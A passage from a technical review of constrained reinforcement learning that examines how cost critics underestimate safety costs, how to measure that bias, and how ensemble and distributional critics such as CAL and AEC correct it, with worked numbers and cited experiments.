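An agent must incur a safety cost to correct its underestimate of that cost, and it can correct the underestimate only as fast as it can change its policy. In a test on an advertising platform, Wu and colleagues could update the bidding policy only once a week, and the platform recorded 51.2 million bids in that time. An underestimate in that policy would have affected a whole week of bids before anyone could correct it.

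### Is underestimation always the worse error?

Gao and colleagues argue that underestimating cost in constrained learning can do more damage than overestimating reward in ordinary reinforcement learning. This comparison does not establish whether underestimating cost is worse than overestimating it. They also say that neither underestimating nor overestimating cost is harmful in every state.

Underestimation is clearly worse if the budget marks a limit that the agent must not cross, such as a legal one. In the speed example, no gain in reward then makes up for a true cost of 6, whereas a true cost of 4 only wastes some reward. Harm may instead grow steadily with cost, and the designer may have set the budget where an extra unit of cost does as much harm as the reward it brings is worth. Each unit of cost in the speed example then counts as a loss of 1, and the best possible result is 10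 − 5 = 5. A bias of −1 gives 4.95 and a bias of +1 gives 4.94, so overestimation is slightly worse, but both losses are small. Designers rarely know the harm per unit of cost, but if they have deliberately set the budget well below the level at which harm begins, a small underestimate may do less damage than an overestimate of the same size.

It also matters whether costs incurred during training do real harm. In a simulator they don't, so only the final policy has to be safe. Gao and colleagues note that underestimation generally encourages exploration and overestimation discourages it. An agent that underestimates cost early on may try a route that a cautious agent would avoid and discover that it is safe.

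Overestimation can also make the agent less safe if it inflates the cost of the safer actions. Suppose two routes to the goal earn the same reward. The northern one has a true discounted cost of 2.0 and the southern one 3.0, with a budget of 2.5. The critic estimates the southern route correctly but puts the northern one at 4.0, so the robot takes the southern route and goes over budget. This may partly explain why 5 led to more violations than 3 when Gao and colleagues added fixed constants to the cost estimate. In the example, λ rises whether it is updated from the critic's estimate or the measured cost, since both are 3.0. But a higher λ gives more weight to the critic's mistaken ranking, so the robot becomes even less likely to try the northern route and find out that it is safe.

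## Measuring the bias and testing a correction

The cost critic tries to predict an average over many runs of the current policy, so in a simulator one can check it by running that policy. Training has to stop first, so that neither the policy nor the critic changes. The tester then picks N pairs of a state and an action, starts a run from each pair, lets the policy choose every later action, and adds up the discounted cost G_i of each run. These sums give an estimate of the bias:

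bias ≈ average over i of [ Q̂_c(s_i, a_i) − G_i ]

If the critic's cost estimates average 1.9 and the actual costs of the runs average 2.6, the bias is −0.7, an underestimate equal to 28% of the running example's discounted budget of 2.5.

Fujimoto and colleagues measured the bias in reward estimates by averaging the critic's estimates over 10,000 states and comparing the result with the average return of 1,000 episodes that started from states in the replay buffer. Comparing separate averages shows the overall bias but not which states have errors. Pairing each estimate with a run from the same state shows both.

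Papers use different sign conventions for bias. *Constrained Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning in Imagination* (2026) defines bias as true cost minus predicted cost, so a positive value there means underestimation.

### Choosing the states and the policy

The budget limits the cost from the start of an episode, so starting states are the natural choice for checking whether the agent respects it. States from the replay buffer are better for judging the actor's updates, since the actor learns from them. Either way, the critic's estimates and the measured costs must come from the same kind of state. A running robot starts from rest, so if speed is the cost, its first states have a lower future cost than states in mid-run. Comparing estimates for mid-run states with costs measured from the start would make an exact critic seem to overestimate.

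The runs must also follow the policy whose cost the critic estimates. In SAC that policy is random, but many programs switch off the randomness for testing. Suppose the random policy has a true cost of 3.0, its deterministic version has a true cost of 2.4, and the critic estimates 2.7. The bias is −0.3, but a test without randomness would give +0.3. If the actor is deterministic and noise is added only to collect data, the noise should be off. Some algorithms explore with a separate policy. For example, the method in *Off-Policy Safe Reinforcement Learning with Constrained Optimistic Exploration* (Li, Kooij and Spaan, 2026) shifts the robot's actions towards higher estimated reward during data collection. Runs of that exploration policy measure the cost incurred during training, not the critic's bias.

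An average over all states can hide a large error near hazards. If the critic's estimates are 6 too low in the 5% of states closest to a hazard and 0.2 too high in the rest, the average bias is −0.11. The tester should therefore report the bias in dangerous states separately. The tester should also start extra runs from those states, because a sample of 1,000 states would include only about 50 of them.

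The definition of a dangerous state must not depend on a run's outcome. Suppose the critic correctly estimates a cost of 2.5 in every state, and a quarter of the runs have a cost of 10 while the rest have none. If the tester labels the states with high-cost runs dangerous, the critic will appear to be 7.5 too low there and 2.5 too high elsewhere. Sorting states by the critic's estimate has a similar flaw, because the lowest estimates tend to be those with negative errors. Sorting them by distance to the nearest hazard avoids both problems.

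### How many episodes

If the discounted cost of a single episode has a standard deviation of 3, the average over N episodes has a standard error of 3/√N, which is 0.3 for 100 episodes and about 0.095 for 1,000. A bias of −0.25, a tenth of the discounted budget, would be smaller than one standard error with 100 episodes, but 2.6 times the standard error with 1,000.

This precision takes a lot of simulation. A thousand episodes of 1,000 steps make a million steps per measurement, a tenth of the ten million steps Gao and colleagues used to train their agents. Stopping each run after 500 steps halves the work and, at γ = 0.99, omits only 0.7% of the discounted total if the cost per step is constant. Neighbouring states in an episode share most of their future costs, so taking many states from one episode saves less simulation than it seems to, and the standard error should be based on the number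 of episodes, not states.

Rare accidents make the usual formula unreliable. Suppose 2% of episodes have a discounted cost of 20 and the rest have none. The true average is 0.4 and the standard deviation is 2.8, close to the value above. But a sample of 100 episodes has a 13% chance of containing no accidents. In that case, the measured cost and its apparent standard error are both zero, so a correct estimate of 0.4 looks definitely too high.

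Outside a simulator, every test episode can do real harm. *Efficient Policy Evaluation with Safety Constraint for Reinforcement Learning* (2024) addresses this with an estimator called SCOPE. In simulations, SCOPE matched the accuracy of ordinary test runs at 42.5% of their safety cost, compared with 88% for an existing method.

### Two ways to misread an exact critic

Programs usually log the total cost of an episode, but converting a total of 25 into a discounted cost of 2.5 is accurate only if the cost is spread evenly over the episode. If the robot spent its first 25 steps in a hazard, an exact estimate of 22.2 would appear 19.7 too high, and if it spent its last 25 steps there, an exact estimate would appear 2.5 too low. The program therefore needs to store the cost of each step.

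The time limit causes the other misreading. A critic that looks past the limit, as the earlier section recommended, predicts 2.5 wherever the robot incurs a steady cost of 0.025 per step. With 50 steps left in the episode, the record contains only

0.025 × (1 − 0.99⁵⁰)/(1 − 0.99) ≈ 0.99

so the critic seems to overestimate by 1.51. Averaged over all the states of a 1,000-step episode, this false overestimate is about 0.25. It could hide a real underestimate of the same size. The tester can let the runs continue past the limit or use only states with at least 460 steps left, where less than 1% of the cost is missing.

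### Measurements on uncorrected critics

Wu and colleagues measured the bias of SAC-Lagrangian during training on two example tasks, each time running the current policy for 100 episodes and averaging the discounted costs. They found severe underestimation, and the agent also kept to its budget poorly. Gao and colleagues used 1,000 episodes per measurement for CPO and PID Lagrangian, and report that both critics were consistently and significantly too low in several environments. Both papers plot the bias over training but don't state its size in the text. Their evidence is stronger on the sign of the bias than on how much of a given budget violation it explains.

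Li and colleagues compared critics' cost estimates with the costs recorded in test runs on five navigation tasks with a budget of 10 per episode. The estimates were too low early in training, when training and test costs also exceeded the budget. All the off-policy methods in this comparison already included some correction. Li and colleagues conclude that, when costs are rare, underestimation limits performance more than the way the agent explores. But the timing doesn't show which problem causes the other. Underestimation can lead to riskier behaviour, but if the policy becomes riskier for another reason, a critic that lags behind it will also underestimate costs.

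A simpler check compares predicted and actual cost one step at a time. *Constrained Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning in Imagination* does this for a learned model of immediate cost and reports an error of about 0.05 over 14 predicted steps. The paper checked the cost of moving too fast, but not the rare, irreversible losses in the combat game it also studies. This kind of check also cannot detect errors that build up when a critic learns from its own estimates of later costs.

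### Why were the on-policy critics too low?

Unlike Q-learning targets, the targets in CPO and PID Lagrangian don't take the lowest cost estimate among the next actions. The actor's updates can still cause underestimation, but an on-policy agent then collects new data with the updated policy and observes the actual costs of the chosen actions. An error from selection can persist only through the part of the target that reuses the critic's earlier estimates.

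That part is probably smaller than in off-policy training. Gao and colleagues use generalised advantage estimation, which mixes sums of observed costs over one step, two steps and so on, each completed by the critic's estimate of what follows. If the critic's targets use the same mixture, with their mixing parameter of 0.95, the share of a uniform error that passes into the next target is

0.99 × 0.05/(1 − 0.99 × 0.95) ≈ 0.83

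A one-step target passes on 0.99 of the error. If the critic fits its targets exactly in each round, the error falls below a tenth of its original size after 13 rounds, compared with 230 for one-step targets. Selection could therefore explain a lasting bias only if it kept producing new errors.

A critic can also appear to underestimate costs for reasons unrelated to selection. Gao and colleagues normalise costs in their implementation to keep training stable. If a program halves all costs for training and the tester forgets to convert the critic's output back, an exact critic will show 1.25 when the measured cost is 2.5.

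A penalty on large outputs would also lower the estimates. *Safety Modulation* (2025) adds a squared penalty to its cost critic in order to prevent overestimation of risk. Suppose training minimises (Q − y)² + μQ², where y is a one-step target and μ the weight of the penalty. For a steady cost c per step, the estimate settles at

Q = c/(1 + μ − γ)

With c = 0.025 and γ = 0.99, the correct value is 2.5. A penalty weight of only 0.001 lowers the estimate to 2.27, and a weight of 0.01 lowers it to 1.25, half the correct value, because each target includes an estimate that the penalty has already lowered. Gao and colleagues list a "normalization coefficient" of 0.001 for every method they tested, which could be the weight of a penalty on the critic or part of the scaling of costs.

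One test would separate some of these explanations: freeze the policy, but go on training the critic on new data from it.

| Explanation | Expected bias during training | After freezing the policy |
|---|---|---|
| Actor selects on errors | Too low, mainly while the agent is reducing cost | Fades |
| Critic lags behind the policy | Too low as cost rises, too high as it falls | Fades |
| Starting values near zero | Too low early on | Fades |
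| Output still in scaled units | Wrong by a constant factor | Remains |
| Penalty on large estimates | Too low throughout | Remains |

The published curves come from policies that were still changing, so the critics' estimates may have lagged behind them. But lag alone is unlikely to explain a consistently negative bias unless the policies' costs kept rising. The critics' starting values are also unlikely to explain it alone, because their effect should have faded during training. The curves can't distinguish the effect of selection from that of a scaling error or a penalty. This matters when choosing a correction because converting the units or removing the penalty is simpler than adding more critics.

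### The comparison a correction has to win

When the multiplier is updated using the critic's cost estimates, raising every estimate by the same amount has the same effect as lowering the budget. A correction that makes an agent safer may therefore do no more than a smaller budget would. To test this, the experimenter should train the uncorrected method with several smaller budgets, measure the true cost of each resulting policy, and compare its reward with that of the corrected method where their true costs match. The following numbers are invented to illustrate the comparison.

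| Method | Budget per episode | True cost per episode | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uncorrected | 25 | 34 | 22.0 |
| Uncorrected | 15 | 22 | 19.0 |
| Uncorrected | 10 | 16 | 16.0 |
| Corrected | 25 | 22 | 20.5 |

At the same budget of 25, the corrected agent earns 1.5 less reward than the uncorrected agent, which earned its 22.0 by exceeding the limit. At the same true cost of 22, the corrected agent earns 1.5 more. If it had earned only 19.0, the correction would have been no better than giving the uncorrected agent a smaller budget, and anything below 19.0 would have been worse. When no two runs have exactly the same true cost, linear interpolation between the two uncorrected runs nearest in cost gives a reasonable comparison.

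The smaller budget may have to be negative. If the critic underestimates cost by 3 everywhere and the discounted budget is 2.5, the uncorrected agent reaches a true cost of 2.5 only with a budget of −0.5. This is valid if the network can output negative numbers. If the multiplier is updated from measured cost instead of the critic's estimate, the uncorrected agent should settle near the budget without any adjustment, and a difference in reward then reflects how well the critics rank actions.

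Neither Wu and colleagues nor Gao and colleagues ran this control. Wu and colleagues varied the strength of their correction, the number of critics and other settings, but not the budget of the uncorrected method. They did rule out the possibility that their results came only from more frequent network updates. Their algorithm makes up to 40 updates per environment step, so they also gave the competing off-policy methods more updates, up to 20 per step on two tasks, which improved those methods' rewards but not their compliance with the budget. In their main experiments, Li and colleagues likewise used one budget per group of tasks for all methods.

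Gao and colleagues came closest to running the control when they replaced their correction, which adds cost near remembered unsafe states, with the constants 3, 5 and 15. All three gave worse policies than the full method, which suggests that it matters which states receive the extra cost. However, they did not choose the constants to match the full method's true cost. A constant's effect also depends on where it is added. Adding 3 to the critic's estimate lowers the discounted budget by 3, whereas adding 3 to the cost of every step would lower it by about 300.

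They also tested budgets of 0, 15 and 25, but with the corrected method only. Their own theory makes the missing comparison relevant. It bounds the cost of the next policy by

d − I + a term for the size of the policy update

where I is the expected discounted sum of the added costs. CPO has a bound of the same form without I, so if I were constant, lowering CPO's budget by I would give the same guarantee. Gao and colleagues do recognise the problem of unmatched costs. They warn that CPO's higher reward on one task doesn't mean a better policy, because CPO had exceeded the limit.

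### What to report

Training cost and test cost can rank methods differently, so an experiment should report both. The two are nearly the same for on-policy methods, but an off-policy agent may explore with one policy and be tested with another. Li and colleagues trained simulated cars to cross an intersection and tested each method in 2,000 runs. Wu and colleagues' algorithm, CAL, had 739 collisions and departures from the road during training, against 1,123 for Li and colleagues' algorithm, COX-Q. In the test, CAL had 23 collisions and COX-Q had 12. Wu and colleagues split training into quarters and show the spread of episode costs in each, so readers can also see whether an agent caused most of its harm early or kept causing it.

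The report should give the budget, the reward at matched true cost, and the uncorrected runs used for the match. It should also give the spread of any average cost. If half of the trained agents incur a cost of 0 per episode and the other half incur 50, the average is 25, even though half of them are far over the limit.

The spread between training runs with different random seeds is separate from the spread between test episodes. Wu and colleagues and Gao and colleagues used six seeds, and Li and colleagues used ten for the velocity and navigation tasks. If the cost varies between seeds with a standard deviation of 5, the standard error is 2.0 with six seeds and 1.6 with ten. The driving experiment used only one seed per method because training took so long. Its 2,000 test runs measure the trained policies well but can't show whether another training run would rank the methods the same way.

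Unfinished tasks need their own column, because an agent can keep its cost low by doing very little. *Stochastic Minimum-Cost Reach-Avoid Reinforcement Learning* (2026) found that several competing methods often stayed in safe areas without completing the task. Collision counts alone don't show whether an agent finished. In Li and colleagues' test of overtaking on a two-lane road, COX-Q had 99 collisions in 2,000 runs, and a version of ORAC, an earlier cautious method, had 97. But ORAC ran out of time in 887 runs and COX-Q in none. If each run had only one of the recorded outcomes, ORAC completed 1,013 runs, with 9.6 collisions per 100 completed runs, and COX-Q completed 1,897, with 5.2.

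## Combining several cost critics into a cautious estimate

A program can train several cost critics on the same task and combine their estimates into one that is deliberately high. Researchers first combined critics to correct overestimates of reward, so the best-known methods take the lowest estimate, but a program estimating cost has to take a high one.

### Several critics for reward

An ordinary Q-learning agent uses the same noisy estimates to choose the next action and to evaluate it. *Double Q-learning* (van Hasselt, 2010) separated the two steps. Its agent keeps two sets of estimates, A and B, trained on different experiences. To form a target for A, the agent chooses the next action with the highest value in A but uses B's estimate of that action's value. If the agent chose the action because of an overestimate in A, B's error for that action is still zero on average.

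Van Hasselt tested Q-learning and double Q-learning on roulette, with 170 possible bets and the option of walking away for a payoff of $0. Almost every one-dollar bet loses 5.3 cents on average. After 100,000 rounds of updates, Q-learning with one of two learning-rate schedules estimated that every bet was worth between $22.63 and $22.67. Double Q-learning converged much more quickly and did not noticeably underestimate the bets' values.

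The same separation would work for cost. In the earlier example of five actions with a true cost of 10 and errors with a standard deviation of 2, critic A's lowest estimate averages 7.67, but critic B's estimate for the same action averages 10, provided B's errors are independent of A's. Fujimoto and colleagues point out that two critics in an actor-critic agent aren't independent, because the critics learn from the same replay buffer and from each other's estimates. Some overestimation remained when the researchers trained two actors and two critics with van Hasselt's method. Their algorithm, TD3, therefore uses the smaller of the two estimates in the target, and its single actor learns from only one of the critics.

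Lan, Pan and colleagues (2020), in *Maxmin Q-learning*, extended the minimum from two critics to N. They assumed M equally good actions, with independent errors spread evenly between −τ and τ, and derived the average error of the target:

bias = γτ(1 − 2t), where t = 1/(1 + 1/N) · 2/(2 + 1/N) · … · M/(M + 1/N)

With one critic, this is Thrun and Schwartz's formula for overestimation. As the number of critics N grows, t approaches 1 and the bias falls towards −γτ, so N controls both the size and the sign of the bias.

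Lan and colleagues also showed that whether overestimation or underestimation works better depends on the task. In their test, one action ended the episode with a reward of zero, and the other led to a state with eight actions whose rewards were very noisy. When the noisy rewards were slightly positive on average, Q-learning, which tends to overestimate values, found the best policy fastest, and Double Q-learning, which tends to underestimate them, settled on a worse one. When they were slightly negative, Double Q-learning was fastest. By analogy, overestimating cost helps when the uncertain region is dangerous and hurts when it is safe.

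In Maxmin Q-learning, adding critics always strengthens the correction. *Randomized Ensembled Double Q-Learning* (2021) introduced REDQ, which avoids this by taking the minimum over a small random subset of the critics for each target. REDQ usually uses ten critics and a subset of two. *Dropout Q-Functions for Doubly Efficient Reinforcement Learning* (2021) explains that REDQ needs the correction because it makes many updates per environment step, which increases overestimation. By the same reasoning, the frequent updates in Wu and colleagues' algorithm CAL should increase the underestimation of cost.

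### Reversing the sign

For an agent that minimises cost, the largest cost estimate is the counterpart of the smallest reward estimate. Reversing the signs in Lan and colleagues' formula gives the bias when the target uses the largest of N cost estimates for each action and the agent takes the action where that largest estimate is lowest. The table assumes errors with a standard deviation of 2 and leaves out the factor γ.

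| Cost critics | 2 similar actions | 5 similar actions | 20 similar actions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −1.15 | −2.31 | −3.13 |
| 2 | +0.23 | −0.90 | −2.12 |
| 3 | +0.99 | 0.00 | −1.21 |
| 5 | +1.78 | +1.04 | +0.01 |

Three critics remove the bias for five actions, but twenty actions require five critics. A robot with continuous actions has no fixed number of similar actions, so a designer can't use the formula to calculate how many critics are needed. If the program takes the minimum of the critics' estimates, as reward code does, two critics and five actions give a bias of −2.83, worse than a single critic's −2.31.

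Using the minimum for cost, as is done for reward, also draws the agent towards actions it knows little about. Suppose two actions both have a true cost of 10, and the critics' errors have a standard deviation of 0.5 for a familiar action and 4 for an unfamiliar one. The smaller of two estimates averages 9.7 for the familiar action and 7.7 for the unfamiliar one, so the unfamiliar action looks safer. The larger estimate averages 10.3 and 12.3 respectively, so the unfamiliar action looks more dangerous. Fujimoto and colleagues saw a preference for well-known states as an advantage of using the minimum for reward, but for cost only the maximum produces this preference.

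*Latent Q-Barrier Shielding for Safe In-Context Reinforcement Learning* (2026) uses four cost critics. Its targets use the larger estimate from two critics drawn at random with replacement. REDQ does much the same for reward, but takes the smaller estimate. One time in four, both draws pick the same critic, so taking the maximum adds no caution. When the trained agent acts, a safety check uses the largest of all four estimates.

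### Mean plus k standard deviations

Wu and colleagues use an upper confidence bound, which lets the designer adjust the caution without changing the number of critics. They train E cost critics on the same data from different starting weights and calculate

Q_UCB(s, a) = m(s, a) + k · σ(s, a)

where m is the average of the E estimates and σ is their standard deviation. The standard deviation serves as a measure of epistemic uncertainty, which is uncertainty from too little data. It does not measure how much the cost varies from one run to the next, and critics that all know the average cost of a gamble will agree on it.

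Suppose five critics estimate 1.8, 2.0, 2.2, 2.6 and 3.4 for the same action. Their mean is 2.4 and their standard deviation is 0.57. Against a discounted budget of 2.5, the choice of k decides whether the action looks acceptable:

| k | Cautious estimate | Compared with the budget of 2.5 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2.40 | Under |
| 0.5 | 2.68 | Over |
| 2 | 3.53 | Over |

Wu and colleagues divide by E, the number of critics, when they calculate the standard deviation. Many statistics functions divide by E − 1 instead, which makes the standard deviation, and therefore the added caution, 12% larger with five critics and 41% larger with two.

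With two critics, k = 1 gives exactly the maximum and k = −1 gives the minimum, because each estimate lies one standard deviation from their mean. With more than two critics, the rules differ. If the errors are independent and normal with a standard deviation of 1, each rule raises the estimate above the mean by the following average amounts.

| Critics | Maximum | k = 0.5 | k = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
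| 2 | 0.56 | 0.28 | 0.56 |
| 4 | 1.03 | 0.40 | 0.80 |
| 6 | 1.27 | 0.43 | 0.87 |
| 10 | 1.54 | 0.46 | 0.92 |

The maximum of the critics' estimates keeps rising as critics are added, while the upper confidence bound soon levels off. With the bound, a designer can therefore add critics to steady the estimate without making the agent much more cautious.

Averaging also removes part of the underestimation, even with k = 0. In the five-action example, an agent that picks the lowest estimate of a single critic underestimates the cost by 2.33. Averaging four independent critics halves the noise, so an agent that picks the lowest average underestimates the cost by 1.16. With k = 0.5, the chosen action's cautious estimate is about 0.4 too low, and with k = 1 it is about 0.2 too high.

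### Caution in the actor or in the target

A program can use the cautious estimate when it updates the actor, when it forms the critics' targets, or both. In the actor's objective the extra kσ counts once. In the target it accumulates, just as a selection error does. If kσ is the same everywhere, the resulting bias is

b = γkσ/(1 − γ)

With kσ = 0.05 and γ = 0.99, the bias is 4.95, almost twice the discounted budget of 2.5, so even a robot that never enters a hazard would appear to be over budget. Adding the same 0.05 in the actor's objective instead raises the estimate by only 0.05. Gao and colleagues noted that overestimates of cost usually spread little, but the robot can't avoid an overestimate that applies to every action.

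A correction in the target does have the advantage of acting where the selection error arises. In the earlier example, a selection error of 0.01 per step grew into a bias of −0.99. Adding 0.01 in the target cancels this bias completely, whereas a correction in the actor has to add the full 0.99. But an error in the target's correction grows in the same way, so adding 0.02 instead of 0.01 turns the bias into +0.99.

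CAL uses the upper confidence bound in the actor's objective and in the update of the multiplier λ, but not in the critics' targets. Each cost critic learns from its own slow copy, which lets the critics disagree more than they would with a shared target. Suppose each critic misses its targets by a constant amount, and these amounts have a standard deviation of 0.01 across the critics. With separate targets and a discount factor of 0.99, the errors accumulate, and the critics' estimates differ with a standard deviation of 0.01/(1 − 0.99) = 1. With a shared target, the standard deviation stays at 0.01. A value of k that suits separate targets may therefore add almost no caution with a shared one.

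*Don't Trade Off Safety* (2025), which learns from a fixed dataset, also applies the upper confidence bound when it extracts the policy and compares the result with the budget. *Optimistic Exploration for Risk-Averse Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (2025) instead uses an ensemble optimistically, building a lower confidence bound on cost for the policy that explores.

### How much caution Wu and colleagues used

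Wu and colleagues set k to 0.5 in every benchmark task except one, where they used 0.8. When they set k to 0, which still averages the critics, the agent broke its budget much more often. Averaging alone was not enough in PointButton2 and CarButton1, where a robot has to press the right button while avoiding fixed and moving obstacles. The agent never reached a policy that met the budget in either task.

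Larger values of k generally lowered the cost in training and in tests, but the largest values also reduced the reward. Wu and colleagues show this drop in reward only as curves.

The value k = 0.5 may not suit other algorithms, because CAL also relies on its augmented Lagrangian term for stability. In an earlier test without that term, Wu and colleagues found that k = 2 kept the cautious estimate above the true cost for most of training. CAL with k = 0.5 went over budget less often than versions that relied only on a much larger k. An ordinary SAC-Lagrangian agent with the upper confidence bound added will therefore probably need a different k.

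CAL used four cost critics for the speed-limit tasks and six for navigation. More critics generally meant lower costs, but overall performance did not depend much on the number. This fits the calculation above, in which going from four critics to ten at k = 0.5 raises the correction only from 0.40 to 0.46. The benefit was small for the hopping robot and for PointButton2, and larger for CarButton2, which is harder. Extra critics add computing time to every update. With six critics and 20 updates per step, CAL already updates a cost critic 120 times for each step the robot takes.

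### Adapting the correction during training

A fixed correction can't work throughout training if the bias changes sign. Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2024), in *Enhancing Off-Policy Constrained Reinforcement Learning through Adaptive Ensemble C Estimation*, tested this on the hopping robot with a speed limit. They held λ at 0, 0.1, 0.5 or 1 and used the minimum, mean or maximum of two cost critics in the target. The direction of the bias depended on λ, and no single rule worked in every case. Their plots show mainly overestimation at λ = 0 and underestimation at the higher values.

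Selection on cost errors can't explain the overestimation at λ = 0. Correlated errors in the reward and cost critics might explain it, since running faster raises both reward and cost in this task.

Zhang and colleagues' method, Adaptive Ensemble C-learning (AEC), trains N cost critics and adjusts a whole number K between −(N − 1) and N − 1. If K is positive, the target uses the mean of the N − K highest estimates. If K is negative, it uses the mean of the N − |K| lowest. With the five estimates from before, the possibilities include:

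| K | Estimates used | Result |
|---|---|---|
| −4 | 1.8 | 1.80 |
| −2 | 1.8, 2.0, 2.2 | 2.00 |
| 0 | All five | 2.40 |
| +2 | 2.2, 2.6, 3.4 | 2.73 |
| +4 | 3.4 | 3.40 |

To set K, the program runs the current policy from a random starting state and records the discounted cost that follows each step. It subtracts these costs from the critics' estimates, averages the differences, and passes the result to a PID controller. K should fall when the critics overestimate the cost and rise when they underestimate it. With positive gains, the paper's formula does the reverse, so an implementation needs negative gains or the opposite sign for the error.

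Zhang and colleagues also prove that the bias increases with K, and conclude that, with enough critics, raising K can turn the bias from negative to positive. Their lower bound on the bias at the largest K is γτ(1 + 2t), which can't be right because no target in their model can be wrong by more than γτ. The sign-reversed formula from Lan and colleagues gives γτ(2t − 1), which is also positive when N is large enough, so the conclusion still holds.

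The feedback depends on accurate cost measurements. When accidents are rare, as in the earlier example of one episode in 50, most test runs contain none, so an exact critic looks too high and the controller tends to lower K. Costs that go unmeasured because a run has ended have the same effect. The same K also applies to every state, so it can't correct critics whose estimates are too low near hazards and too high on open floor.

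AEC corrects only the target, and the actor uses the ordinary cost critic. AEC is meant to remove bias, whereas CAL is meant to overestimate the true cost. Zhang and colleagues update λ by comparing the budget with the critics' estimates for the starting states of past episodes, using the current policy's actions. This avoids averaging over the states that earlier policies visited.

The paper adds these changes to SAC, creating AECSAC, and to an algorithm whose critics predict a distribution of outcomes, creating AECTQC. It compares both with five on-policy algorithms on nine robot tasks, using five training runs each. Five tasks limited a robot's speed, two rewarded running in a circle without leaving a safe zone, and two involved navigation with hazards. The table gives average reward, with average cost in brackets. The third column shows whichever on-policy algorithm earned the most reward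 with an average cost within the budget. The paper defines the constraint using discounted cost, but its plots label the cost as episode cost.

| Task | Budget | Best on-policy result | AECSAC | AECTQC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ant, speed | 103.12 | 1,469 (101.4) | 1,646 (93.0) | 1,765 (103.17) |
| HalfCheetah, speed | 151.99 | 1,486 (151.8) | 1,561 (150.8) | 1,464 (141.0) |
| Humanoid, speed | 20.14 | 4,578 (19.4) | 5,102 (18.7) | 4,959 (20.16) |
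| Swimmer, speed | 24.52 | 36.7 (23.5) | 45.8 (18.1) | 51.8 (24.1) |
| Walker2d, speed | 81.89 | 2,186 (79.5) | 2,954 (77.9) | 2,826 (80.3) |
| Ant, circle | 50 | 763 (46.0) | 3,636 (48.3) | 4,022 (49.7) |
| Humanoid, circle | 50 | 593 (47.5) | 1,936 (48.5) | 1,692 (50.08) |
| PointGoal1 | 3 | 5.8 (2.8) | 22.2 (2.9) | 8.1 (3.35) |
| CarGoal1 | 3 | 3.5 (2.4) | 7.4 (1.3) | 4.9 (0.4) |

AECSAC kept its average cost within budget on all nine tasks and earned more reward than every on-policy algorithm that also stayed within budget. AECTQC's average cost went over budget on four tasks, though by less than 0.2% on three of them. Some individual AECSAC runs probably went over too, since its cost on PointGoal1 averaged 2.9 with a standard deviation of 1.3, against a budget of 3.

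These rewards don't show how much AEC itself contributed, because off-policy algorithms differ from on-policy ones in many other ways. A more direct test on Walker2d and Swimmer compared AEC with the plain average of the same number of critics. The learning curves fluctuated more with the plain average. Using 10, 15 or 20 critics made little difference.

Removing the starting-state comparison made the agent stay far below its budget on Walker2d and go far over it on Swimmer. The Walker2d result would be expected if the robot starts from rest, because including states from mid-run then makes the policy look too costly.

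### When the critics share an error

The standard deviation of an ensemble measures only how much the critics disagree, so it can't reveal an error they all share. Suppose the true cost in the five-critic example is 3.9, and every critic is too low by 1.5 on top of its individual error. The mean is still 2.4 and the standard deviation is still 0.57. Even with k = 2, the cautious estimate of 3.53 is below the true cost.

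Partly shared errors weaken both benefits of an ensemble. If each critic's error has a standard deviation of σ_e and any two critics' errors have a correlation of ρ, the typical disagreement shrinks in proportion to √(1 − ρ). The average of the critics has an error of

σ_e · √(ρ + (1 − ρ)/E)

With four critics and ρ = 0.9, averaging removes only about 4% of the noise, and the critics disagree 68% less than they would with independent errors. In the five-action example with k = 0.5, the cautious estimate is about 2.0 too low, compared with 0.4 when the errors are independent.

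Cost critics in one agent can share errors for many reasons. They usually learn from the same data with the same network design, and their slowly updated copies lag behind when the policy changes. If the program treats a time limit as the true end of an episode, every critic learns that mistake. When costs are rare, all the critics may estimate a cost near zero before the robot has met a hazard. Wu and colleagues found that the upper confidence bound did not overestimate early in training on PointButton2, unlike on the hopping robot, which they attribute to costs being rare.

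Giving the critics different data makes their errors less alike. Van Hasselt's two estimators learn from separate experiences, and Lan and colleagues update each critic on different random batches. Wu and colleagues' critics differ only in their starting weights. With separate data, however, each critic has less to learn from, and the critics still can't detect a hazard that appears in none of the data.

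### Using the variance of a single critic

Özalp's Stochastic Actor-Critic, which was designed for reward, uses a single critic instead of an ensemble. The critic predicts a mean μ and a standard deviation σ for each action, where σ measures the one-step variation in the target caused by random rewards, random next states and changes in the policy. The algorithm uses μ − βσ in both the target and the actor's objective. For cost, this would have to become μ + βσ.

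The argument for this design is that penalising disagreement discourages the agent from visiting unfamiliar states, which it needs to do to explore. In Özalp's experiments, the single-critic version earned more reward on eight of nine tasks than a version that used the smaller of two critics' estimates. However, Özalp chose β and the rate of dropout (randomly switching off parts of the network in training) separately for each task, which may have favoured the single critic.

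The right β varied widely between tasks. On the hopping robot, raising β from 0 to 0.5 increased the score from 1,132 to 3,364. On a lunar-landing task, the same change reduced the score from 266 to −78. Özalp calls this sensitivity the method's main bottleneck and gives no rule for choosing β in advance.

Caution in the target also compounds here. In a small navigation test, agents with a higher β took longer routes around a danger zone. Özalp attributes this to pessimism passing from one target to the next. If the sign is reversed for cost, β = 0.125 and a standard deviation of 0.4 would again add 0.05 to each target and 4.95 to the final estimate. An ensemble's disagreement can shrink as the critics learn, but more data would not remove this addition if the randomness comes from the environment.

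Özalp did not test the method with a cost budget. The closest evidence on cost comes from Wu and colleagues, who compared CAL with an earlier algorithm that also learns a variance for its cost estimate. They found the learned variance less stable in practice than the variance of an ensemble, and suggest this may partly explain why CAL performed better.

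## Learning the distribution of costs instead of the average

A policy can meet its cost budget on average even though most of its episodes exceed it. *WCSAC* (Yang, Simão et al., 2021) gives an example with two time steps and a budget of 1.95. At each step the agent either stays put at no cost or moves at a cost of 1. If it moves with probability 0.9, its average cost is 1.8, but 81% of its episodes cost 2. A critic that estimates only the average cost would rate this policy as within budget, even if its estimate were exact. To limit the cost of bad episodes, the agent needs a critic that also estimates how much the cost varies.

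### A mean and a variance

The simplest such critic predicts a mean Q_c and a variance V_c for each action. The mean has the usual target. If the state and action determine the immediate cost, Yang and colleagues' formula for the variance simplifies to

V_c(s, a) = γ² · ( E[V_c(s′, a′)] + Var[Q_c(s′, a′)] )

The first term is the variation that remains after the next step, and the second is the variation in expected cost between the possible next states. Suppose an action is equally likely to lead to either of two states, which have expected future costs of 2 and 4 and a variance of 1 each. With γ = 0.99, the action's variance is 0.98 × (1 + 1) = 1.96, so the standard deviation is 1.4.

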